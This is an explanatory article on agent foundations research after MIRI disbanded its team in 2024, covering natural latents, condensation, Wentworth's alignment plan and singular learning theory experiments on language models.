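# Agent Foundations Research After MIRI, 2024 to 2026

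## What MIRI's agent foundations programme was and how it ended in 2024

Agent foundations is research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what an agent is and how it should reason, make decisions and hold goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, started the field in the 2010s in the hope of making advanced AI safe, and kept a team working on it until the end of June 2024. Some members continued the work alone after the team left, and people who had never been on the team were already working on some of the same problems.

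Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, which is how to get a very capable AI to pursue the goals its makers intended. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. The programme was based on the idea that much of the difficulty came before any engineering. Even with a computer of unlimited speed, programmers could not write a program that would reliably pursue a chosen goal in the real world, because nobody had worked out what such a program should compute.

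### What the programme asked

Most theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the world, receiving observations and sending out actions through a fixed channel. A chess program more or less fits this picture, but an AI running on a computer in the world does not. Its hardware is made of the same stuff as everything else, people can copy or edit it, and it is far too small to hold a complete model of a world that contains it. MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave the name embedded agency to the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on.

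Decision theory is one area where the trouble appears. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent's source code and has already run it to see what the agent will do. This person has put a million dollars in a closed box only if, in that run, the agent took the box and left a further thousand dollars that was in plain view. When the real agent chooses, it may reason that the contents of the box can no longer change, so it should take the extra thousand as well. Agents that reason this way find the box empty. For humans this is a philosopher's puzzle, but for programs it is closer to an ordinary situation, since anyone who has the code can run it.

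Another gap is that standard probability theory handles ignorance of facts but assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no physical reasoner does. For example, someone betting on whether a distant digit of pi is a 7, before computing it, should presumably assign a probability of one in ten. The standard theory does not allow that number, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. Researchers call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty.

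Another question is how an agent can keep its goals while its concepts change. Suppose engineers build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and they write the goal in terms of the physics it starts with, as a count of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI has to keep studying physics to get good at the job, and at some point it replaces its atomic theory with a better one whose basic objects are fields. The new theory has no entry for "carbon atom", so the rule has nothing to count. The AI might conclude that diamond never existed and that every plan scores zero. Or it might attach the goal to something in the new theory that resembles a carbon atom in the wrong respect, and fill the world with that instead of diamond.

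A chemist who learned the same physics would still recognise diamond easily, but it is hard to describe how the chemist does this precisely enough to build it into a machine. The example is about carrying a goal from one ontology to another, where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Diamond is a deliberately easy case, because nobody disputes what it is. Goals such as human welfare would raise the same problem and many others.

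### What it produced

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking a limited sum. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's test run, so in Newcomb's problem it leaves the thousand dollars. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) presented Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as a successor to the picture of an agent with a fixed channel. A Cartesian frame describes an agent by a table with its options as rows, the environment's possibilities as columns and the resulting worlds as entries, which lets a theorist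 draw the line between agent and world in more than one way. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) describes finite factored sets, which break a set of possible worlds into independent factors and use the pattern of dependence among variables to infer which came earlier.

These theorems and frameworks are a long way from a design. A logical inductor, for instance, needs far too much computation to run on a practical problem. None of the four settles the diamond case. In its 2024 update, MIRI described progress on alignment, including its own, as small relative to the need.

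### From the 2020 statement to the 2024 departure

In 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy line of research, most of which it kept secret. Soares, who then ran the institute, described the aim as new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections by which engineers train neural networks. In December 2020 he wrote in MIRI's annual update that this project, which was separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory.

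The same update treated agent foundations quite differently. It picked out Cartesian frames as some of the most interesting public work of the year, together with Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may lie outside all of the reasoner's hypotheses. A MIRI employee drew the same line five years later, in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Speaking personally, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said of the failed push that it had been the right bet and had resulted in essentially nothing. (The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, where MIRI's own statements have 2017 to 2020.)

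Still, Soares argued in the 2020 statement that alignment research works under a deadline, so if a line of work goes slowly enough, it is better to drop it and try something else. That argument also applied to agent foundations, which was slow too. Through 2021 and 2022, MIRI supported the team at the same small size and did not try to expand it.

MIRI announced its turn away from research as such on 4 January 2024, in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would put policy and public communication first, and aim for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon said MIRI changed course because it had become less hopeful about a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading the public. GPT-3.5 and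 GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and so had the public's response to warnings about extinction. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, with a median estimate of nine years.

Research remained one of MIRI's objectives, but not everyone there agreed with its new rank. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could supply theoretical frameworks for regulation. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, held that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at all at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. In the spring Harlan Stewart, who runs the institute's newsletter, announced a new research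 team, but it would work on the technical side of AI regulation.

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. According to the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced they had grown increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The announcement praised the team's "stellar work".

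MIRI's official reason was a lack of time, not any fault in the results. It did not cite a lack of money either, and in December MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held going into past fundraisers. In the discussion under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not sponsor the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A staff member replied that the leadership lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally considered its existence net positive, and that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. This doubt is broader than the one in the announcement, because a pause could fix a shortage of time but may not raise the leadership's hope in the work itself.

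### Where the researchers went

On 8 August 2024 Demski published the post *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, after a little over a month without a job and with no funding yet. The decision process that ended the team had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job hunting had taken up much of it since. Demski had opened a Patreon page for monthly subscriptions but did not expect it to become a main source of income. Commenters urged Demski to offer higher subscription tiers, and one pointed out that a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the existing prices.

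Colleagues inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to keep doing roughly the same research, which the post describes as centred on the tiling agents programme. This programme asks when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve some property that matters for safety. The main obstacle is establishing trust in the successor. For example, an agent that acts only on what it can prove might consider a successor that reasons in the same formal system. To approve the successor, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Demski wants to find weaker conditions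 under which trust is still reasonable, first between AI systems and then between humans and AI. In the comments, Demski added that the difficulty comes from having to trust something at least as intelligent as oneself, which one cannot predict in detail, rather than from copying.

In the post, Demski also describes feeling burned out on secret research. The idea at MIRI had been that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to Demski exactly what. Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed the work by cutting off feedback.

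A new institution for this research was slow to form. According to a commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only relatively small amounts. Demski seems to have joined AFFINE. An older profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, lists him as an independent researcher. A newer one, MATS's *Abram Demski*, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, still working on trust between agents. AFFINE remained small. Its organisers reported in a funding application, Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, that they had held a seminar in the Czech Republic with thirty fellows and Demski among the mentors, and they asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare another event.

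The evidence about Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat comes mostly from their work. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, December 2024) recasts finite factored sets as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows that statisticians use to show which variables influence which. Eisenstat was a co-author, and both he and Garrabrant still listed MIRI as their affiliation half a year after the team left, though that may only reflect where they had done the research.

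The paper starts from a situation that no causal graph captures exactly. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y their average, which fixes the temperature, and Z a noisy thermometer reading of Y. Once Y is known, X adds nothing about Z, and once X is known, Y adds nothing about Z either, because X determines Y. By the rules for reading independence off a causal graph, this would imply that Z has nothing to do with X or Y, which is false. The same problem arises whenever someone describes a thing both in detail and in summary.

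Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat each possible world as a point in a space with several independent axes. Every variable, including an average, is a function of the point, and its history is the set of axes it depends on. Two variables are structurally independent when their histories do not overlap (the definition is more careful when something else is already known). The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the axes independent. The framework can therefore describe particles and temperature together. This is relevant to the diamond problem because an AI that changes its model of physics also has to relate a coarse description to a finer one, but the theorem does not determine which coarse description the AI should keep.

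Eisenstat, who had earlier worked on logical uncertainty at MIRI, went on to that further question with condensation, a theory of how to sort information into concepts. Eisenstat published the theory in 2025, and Demski explained it for a wider readership in *Condensation*.

The other main attempt on it came from John Wentworth, an independent researcher outside MIRI, though he and MIRI have had steady exchanges. Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications, left the institute early in 2026 and now works full time on understanding and writing up Wentworth's ideas, many of which he has never properly written down (Duleba, 2026, *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*).

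Wentworth took up MIRI's question about concepts that survive a change of ontology. Predicting how a chunk of the world will affect things far away from it usually takes only a small part of the information in the chunk, much as an engineer needs a gas's temperature and pressure but not the path of every molecule. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at approximately the same ones. If so, an AI that revised its physics would probably still have something like "diamond" among its concepts, and engineers would only have to identify that concept. Humans and neural networks do seem to share many concepts in practice, but *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, notes that nobody had the mathematics to guarantee it, and sets out conditions under which one agent's concepts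 must be translatable into another's.

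## Natural latents and condensation: when different minds must share a concept

Wentworth wants a guarantee of this kind because his plan for aligning AI depends on it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) outlines the plan. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look among them for a good goal, and redirect the part of the AI that searches for plans toward it. Wentworth calls this the median of a range of plans. He works mainly on abstraction because he thinks almost any plan with a chance of success gets stuck on understanding it.

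Engineers looking for a concept inside a network can easily find the wrong one. Suppose they find a pattern that becomes active for every picture of a diamond they try. The pattern may represent diamonds, or just glittering stones. More testing would catch some of these mistakes, but not the ones that matter only in situations nobody thought to test. A theory of shared concepts would help by giving the engineers some reason to expect that the AI has their concept, and a description of what to look for.

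### The natural latents theorem

A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain observations without observing it directly. Take two chunks of gas, some distance apart in a container that has settled into equilibrium, and let X1 and X2 be the exact states of all the molecules in each. The temperature explains what the chunks have in common. Once an observer knows it, the details of one chunk carry no further information about the other, so X1 and X2 are independent given the temperature. *Natural Latents* calls this property mediation. The observer can also work out the temperature from either chunk alone, which is redundancy. A natural latent is a latent variable with both properties. (A real gas has them only approximately.)

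Many variables have one property without the other. A full list of the molecules in both chunks mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from one chunk. Whether the gas is hotter than 20 degrees is redundant, but it does not mediate, because two chunks above 20 degrees still tend to have the same exact temperature. A natural latent has both properties, so it contains everything the chunks share and nothing else.

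The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to observations of X1 and X2 but explain them differently. Alice uses a latent variable A and Bob uses B, and X1 and X2 are independent given either one. Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when A is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If A is natural, Alice can calculate it from X1 with some function f1 and from X2 with some function f2, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal. They are also equal in Bob's model, because he and Alice assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. But once Bob knows B, he treats X1 and X2 as independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. Suppose that, given B, each of them takes some value a with probability p. The probability that both take it is p, because they are always equal, and also p², because they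 are independent. So p is 0 or 1, which means B determines the value of A.

For the converse, Alice needs A to be a function of every latent B that Bob might choose. He might choose X1, which is allowed because once he knows X1, learning X2 cannot change what he thinks about X1. So A has to be a function of X1. Bob might also choose X2, so A has to be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements together are redundancy, and A mediates by assumption, so A is natural.

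The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob may track every molecule, and Alice cannot recover that detail from a temperature. If both latents are natural, however, each determines the other. When an AI revises its physics, the old theory corresponds to Alice and the new one to Bob. As long as both theories predict the same observations and account for the dependence between two parts of the world, the new theory contains enough information to work out any old concept that was natural.

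### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable (one bit for a fair coin), and conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after learning another variable. If X1 and X2 each leave at most r bits of uncertainty about A, and X1 and X2 share at most m bits of information once B is known, then B leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about A.

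The worked example in *Natural Latents* is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so m is zero. The second batch nearly always reveals which side won the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of that comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the range and for which the winner is close to a toss-up. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

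The bound is much weaker when each observation is noisy. Suppose a fair bit goes through two channels, each of which flips it 10% of the time, and X1 and X2 are the outputs. They are independent given the original bit, so m is again zero. But each output leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original, and doubling that gives a bound of 0.94 bits. The original has only one bit of entropy, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing here, even though a guess based on a single output would be right 90% of the time.

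Wentworth and Lorell get around this by grouping observations into large chunks where they can. A single roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias. With two batches of 500 rolls, either batch is enough to estimate the bias well, so the bias is close to a natural latent across the two batches.

The 2025 theorem gives a bound and needs only two observed variables, which answers one of the main complaints about Wentworth's earlier work. Soares, who had pursued the same idea at MIRI some years before, reported in 2023 that the theorem he had examined worked only for infinitely many variables. This was a problem because he wanted to understand what makes a concept like "window" natural, and there are only finitely many windows. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a similar complaint in a longer critique the same year.

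Some of Chan, Lang and Jenner's other objections still stand. One is that the result depends on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of some point, and X1 and X2 are their positions, then either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the displacement between them, and the displacement reveals nothing about the side. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally and minds will therefore tend to divide the world by region. That seems plausible for chunks of gas but is less clear for the particles, which physicists describe both ways. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X1 and X2.

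Another objection in the critique was that information theory doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. Cryptographers have functions that seem easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were Alice's latent scrambled by such a function, B would determine A, but no computer could in practice recover A from B. An AI could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still have a concept of temperature that no engineer would find. Wentworth agreed with this objection in 2023 and said he was already working on it.

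The number of natural latents is also unclear. Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many other concepts, and that a mind's design, training and aims would determine which of them it used. The theorem does not rule this out, because each choice of X1 and X2 can have its own natural latent, or none, and the theorem does not determine which choices a mind will care about.

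### Condensation

Condensation, which Eisenstat wrote up for one of the ILIAD conferences on the mathematics of alignment, handles many overlapping groups of variables together. In *Condensation*, Demski explains it with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk answers from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The notebooks can take up any amount of shelf space, but the clerk should have to fetch as little text as possible. For instance, a notebook on differential equations might be tagged with questions about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the notebooks on those two subjects don't have to repeat the material.

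Suppose two questions have the answers X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2), where S, N1 and N2 are independent fair bits. The desk could keep the three bits in separate notebooks, with both tags on the notebook for S. It could also put all three bits in one notebook, or write one notebook per question and copy S into each.

| Notebooks | Cost of asking for X1 | Cost of asking for X2 | Cost of asking for both |
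|---|---|---|---|
| S, N1 and N2 kept separately | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook with everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Two notebooks, each with a copy of S | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

The clerk must fetch at least as much information as the answers contain, which is 2 bits for one question and 3 for both. With separate notebooks, the clerk fetches exactly this minimum every time, and Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. S, the bit in the shared notebook, is also the natural latent of X1 and X2. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) uses the term local relevance for the general property that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question. Ordinary compressed files lack this property because one usually has to unpack the whole file to read any of it.

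The result depends heavily on guests asking several questions at once. If every guest asked only one, copying S into two notebooks would carry no penalty, and there would be no reason to treat S as a separate concept. Demski admits that the assumption of several questions is hard to justify except by the results it gives, and that a request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one question. He also finds it artificial that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, so the objection from cryptography applies to it as well.

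Eisenstat's main result, the objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 of his 2025 paper), concerns two people who separately organise the answers to the same questions. If both do it perfectly, one can work out the contents of any notebook in the first system from the notebooks in the second that carry at least the same tags. For imperfect systems, the general theorem limits the uncertainty that remains, and the limit tightens as the notebooks approach the ideal pattern of dependence. One may also have to consult a somewhat wider set of notebooks, because information that one person files in one place can end up in neighbouring places in the other's system.

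In 2026, the agreement between natural latents turned out to be a special case of the condensation theorem. Alice can put her natural latent in a notebook tagged with every question, and the rest of each answer in a notebook tagged with only that question. Bob can do the same with his own natural latent. No notebook has more tags than the one holding the latent, so by the theorem, either latent alone determines the other.

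Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these bits determine the third, but no two share any information, so a shared notebook would have nothing to hold. With three separate notebooks, the clerk has to read 3 bits when a guest asks for everything, though the answers contain only 2 bits of information. The clerk could drop the third notebook and work out X3 from the other two, but would then have to read 2 bits instead of 1 for a guest who wants only X3.

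A perfect condensation also requires that a single observation reveal every shared concept behind it, which rules out the noisy channels. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) relaxes this requirement. His "almost perfect condensation" requires only that a concept be recoverable from any sufficiently large set of the observations it affects, which a retrieval cost close to the minimum guarantees. His example uses a collection of loaded dice, with each observation the sum of rolls of two of them. One sum reveals almost nothing about either die, but many sums together reveal how each is loaded. If the dice affect sufficiently different sets of observations, any two systems of concepts that meet the relaxed requirement match one to one, up to small errors. Even without this condition, a small group of concepts in one system determines each concept in the other.

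That weaker form of agreement may be the normal one. Suppose two people summarise a long random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at each tick. One records the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while the other cuts the walk at slightly different times. Both summaries are valid. No record in one exactly matches a record in the other, but a few records from one give a good estimate of any record in the other. Eisenstat expects similar trouble with pictures, where the concepts of a tree and of one of its branches depend on overlapping parts of the scene. To get one human concept out of an AI, an engineer might then have to find several of the AI's concepts and combine them. Eisenstat would like to test these ideas on less artificial examples than the dice.

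### What the plan still lacks

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents and moved on to neighbouring problems in 2025. In his December 2025 update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and describes the search for the next one as wide open. The theory helps identify what information a concept carries, but not the form in which a mind would represent it. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised a similar objection two years earlier. The theory also does not supply the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and the researchers do not know how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level description.

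The update lists as an open problem why nearly all technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggested that human minds cannot follow many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. If the commenter is right, the format comes partly from a human limitation that an AI may not share.

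Wentworth and Lorell know even less about how neural networks store what they learn. They want to find general laws for this, so that researchers could discover natural concepts by looking inside a trained network. They think they will probably need singular learning theory or something like it.

There is some evidence that networks do converge. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) examines identifiability, or whether training determines a model's internal representation, so that separate runs would arrive at the same one. It proves that the intermediate layers of a broad class of networks are nearly identifiable, and checks this by measuring trained models. Much of the remaining ambiguity is linear, meaning that one representation is a rotated or stretched version of another, and a standard statistical method for separating mixed signals removes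 a large part of it. On artificial data, where researchers know the true factors behind each example, the same method separated those factors better than earlier techniques.

This is encouraging for Wentworth, but repeated runs of one kind of network on the same data are the easiest case. Networks with quite different designs also tend to form similar representations, though most learn from photographs and text that people made, so they may be converging on what humans choose to record. Neither finding covers an AI whose understanding of physics has surpassed ours.

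An AI might also share most human concepts but lack the ones the plan needs. A commenter under Wentworth's update argued that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" depend on how human minds work, and so may be natural for people but much less natural for an AI. An AI that predicted people well would presumably need something like these concepts, at least in its model of people. But the commenter worried more about how human values would develop as people learned more and reflected on them. That also seems to depend on the details of human minds, and an accurate concept of what people value today would not show how those values would change.

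The plan's last step assumes that engineers can give an AI's search a new target. Another commenter doubted that minds hold a goal in any one place. Human values are scattered across habits, drives and principles, and the commenter expected the same of the first AI with human-level abilities. A third person replied that people can plan quite well for goals they do not have by imagining they have them, so their planning ability must be easy to redirect, at least for a while.

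The sceptic granted this for about ten minutes of work, but not for fifty years. Suppose someone edits a person's brain so that they will spend those years alone on a well-supplied island, working on one hard problem in number theory. Solving it takes a mind that freely asks which questions are worth pursuing, and such a mind will eventually ask why it is working on this problem. The sceptic considered planting false memories of a promised reward, or a religion in which the problem was sacred, and found a flaw in each, but became somewhat more hopeful about redirecting a mind toward a well-defined research problem. Human values would be a harder target, because the edit would have to survive everything the AI later learned.

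## The ILIAD conferences and singular learning theory, 2024 to 2026

Singular learning theory, which Wentworth and Lorell expect to need, is a branch of statistics with no special connection to agents. Its researchers met agent foundations researchers at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment held in Berkeley, California, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. ILIAD was not a MIRI event, and it can hardly have been a response to the departure of MIRI's team two months earlier, because *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications on 5 June, while the team was still at MIRI.

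About 120 people came. Tickets were free, and much of the programme was an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. There were also five organised tracks. Daniel Hermann led the one on agent foundations, and the announced speakers from that field included Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy. Jesse Hoogland led the track on singular learning theory, where Daniel Murfet was the other prominent speaker. Paul Riechers led a track on computational mechanics, which studies how physical systems store and process information. The announced speakers also included Adam Shai and James Crutchfield, who pioneered computational mechanics. Tom Everitt's track used causal models to study agents' incentives, and Wentworth's, called "How It All Fits Together", was about the direction of the whole field.

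### What singular learning theory measures

Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings of a model give different predictions. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, w1, and then by another, w2, doubling w1 and halving w2 does not change the output, because only the product of the weights matters. Large networks have many such redundancies, so their parameter count overstates their complexity. Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of how they learn.

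The theory measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the parameters must be set to stay close to it. Some nearby settings have a loss, or average prediction error, within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting half as far from the truth. If a model's d parameters can't be changed without affecting its predictions, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much lower.

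For example, suppose the right output is always zero, and a model adds w1 times one input to w2 times another, unrelated input. With suitably scaled inputs, its loss is w1² + w2². The settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The tiny network also has two parameters, but its loss is w1²w2², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its low-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of this cross shrinks in proportion to √ε, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc 100 times smaller but the cross only about six times smaller.

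This matters for learning because a Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all the parameter settings and then shifts it toward those that fit the data. The share that ends up near a particular solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is called the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them at the solution, so nL is the total loss. The other term, λ log n, penalizes complexity. With n examples, it is not possible to reliably distinguish parameter settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. Those settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

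When two solutions fit equally well, the learner prefers the simpler one, which has the lower λ. If their λ values were 1 and 1/2, the learner would favour the simpler one by about 1,000 to 1 after a million examples, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. When one solution fits better, the preference can change as data accumulate, because nL grows in proportion to n and λ log n grows much more slowly. For example, if the simpler solution has a loss 0.01 higher and a λ 10 lower, the learner prefers it until about 9,100 examples and then switches to the more accurate one.

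### Experiments on language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by randomly sampling weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with how coarsely they could round a model's weights before the loss rose by 0.5, which is easier to measure. They used Pythia, a public family of language models, and found that models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), although the fit leaves out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

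Wang and Murfet of Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, used the theory to change what a language model learns. The model had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Such models usually learn to continue repeated phrases. For example, if "the cat" has already appeared, the next "the" makes "cat" more likely. This requires heads in both layers to work together in what researchers call an induction circuit.

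Wang and Murfet estimated how slightly more training on each token (a word or part of one) in its context would change the freedom in each head's weights. They used a statistical analysis of the results to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. They then trained four new models at each of four weightings, counting errors on those tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the weighting was zero. It formed earlier than usual when the weighting was two or four, and the models with the highest weighting often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary training.

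It is not very surprising that a model doesn't learn to predict repetitions when training doesn't reward it, but Wang and Murfet chose the tokens from measurements of the network rather than from a handmade list of repetitions. Their experiment with brackets tests the preference for low λ more directly. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets, on data that fitted two rules equally well: checking the nesting, or just checking that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. On strings where the rules give different answers, 100 networks followed the nesting rule 31% of the time on average, so most had learned to count.

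Wang and Murfet then added strings that raised the estimated λ of the nesting solution and hardly changed that of the counting solution. Both rules gave the same answer on every new string. All 100 retrained networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. Other strings, which should have made counting more complex, raised the average to 50%, but through a different mechanism from the one Wang and Murfet had predicted. The estimated λ fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting.

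The hardest test of the theory so far is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters closes brackets. By disabling parts of the network, they identified the 26 of its 144 components that do this. Separately, they measured how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights at all 154 public training checkpoints. If the theory is a guide to how the model works internally, a component should become more tightly constrained as the model comes to depend on it more.

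From one checkpoint to the next, the two changes had a median correlation of 0.51. However, the constraint on a component correlated almost as well (0.50) with the median dependence across the whole model, so most of the agreement was a trend that all the components shared. In the finished model, ranking components by estimated λ gave fairly similar results to ranking them by the effect of disabling them (0.64), but the agreement fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, a kind of text Ji and colleagues had not used to identify the circuit.

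They also found that the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close to the trained weights, nearly all the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which statisticians can measure without singular learning theory. The 0.98 that Urdshals and colleagues found therefore shows that the usual estimates reflect a real property of a model, but that property may not be λ.

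### Does agent foundations need it?

None of these experiments is about agents. The case for a connection to agents comes from Wentworth and Lorell's search for general laws of how networks store what they learn. For this search, researchers would train networks of several designs on data from the physical world, preferably images or video, and compare what they represent and how. Wentworth values singular learning theory here because he thinks it gives the right picture of what it means for a network to learn something, but he says it does not answer the main question of how a network represents a piece of the world's structure.

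A commenter on Wentworth's update thought even the picture was wrong. A Bayesian learner in effect tries every parameter setting on all the data, whereas real training starts at one setting and takes small steps that reduce the loss, using only local information. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place. Local search can then find it only by chance, in an expected time exponential in 1,000. If training can instead learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, the expected time is exponential in 50, which is far shorter.

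A known example is the task of determining whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Knowing most of the subset gives no better predictions than knowing none of it, so training gets no signal from partial progress. The commenter concluded that what a network can learn depends mainly on the paths between solutions, which λ doesn't capture because it measures the size of the region around one solution. The commenter had not worked out the argument mathematically or tested it, and still considered the Bayesian theory a good tutorial for the harder case.

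Wang and Murfet write that ordinary training finding the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it, not a theorem. Their own results add to that evidence, since they used ordinary training and mostly got the effects they predicted. But their networks could evidently reach both bracket rules, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the simplest solution is hard to reach. Wentworth's plan needs an answer to that, because if two networks can end up with different concepts by taking different paths through training, the laws he is looking for have to cover how a network trains as well as the solution it reaches.

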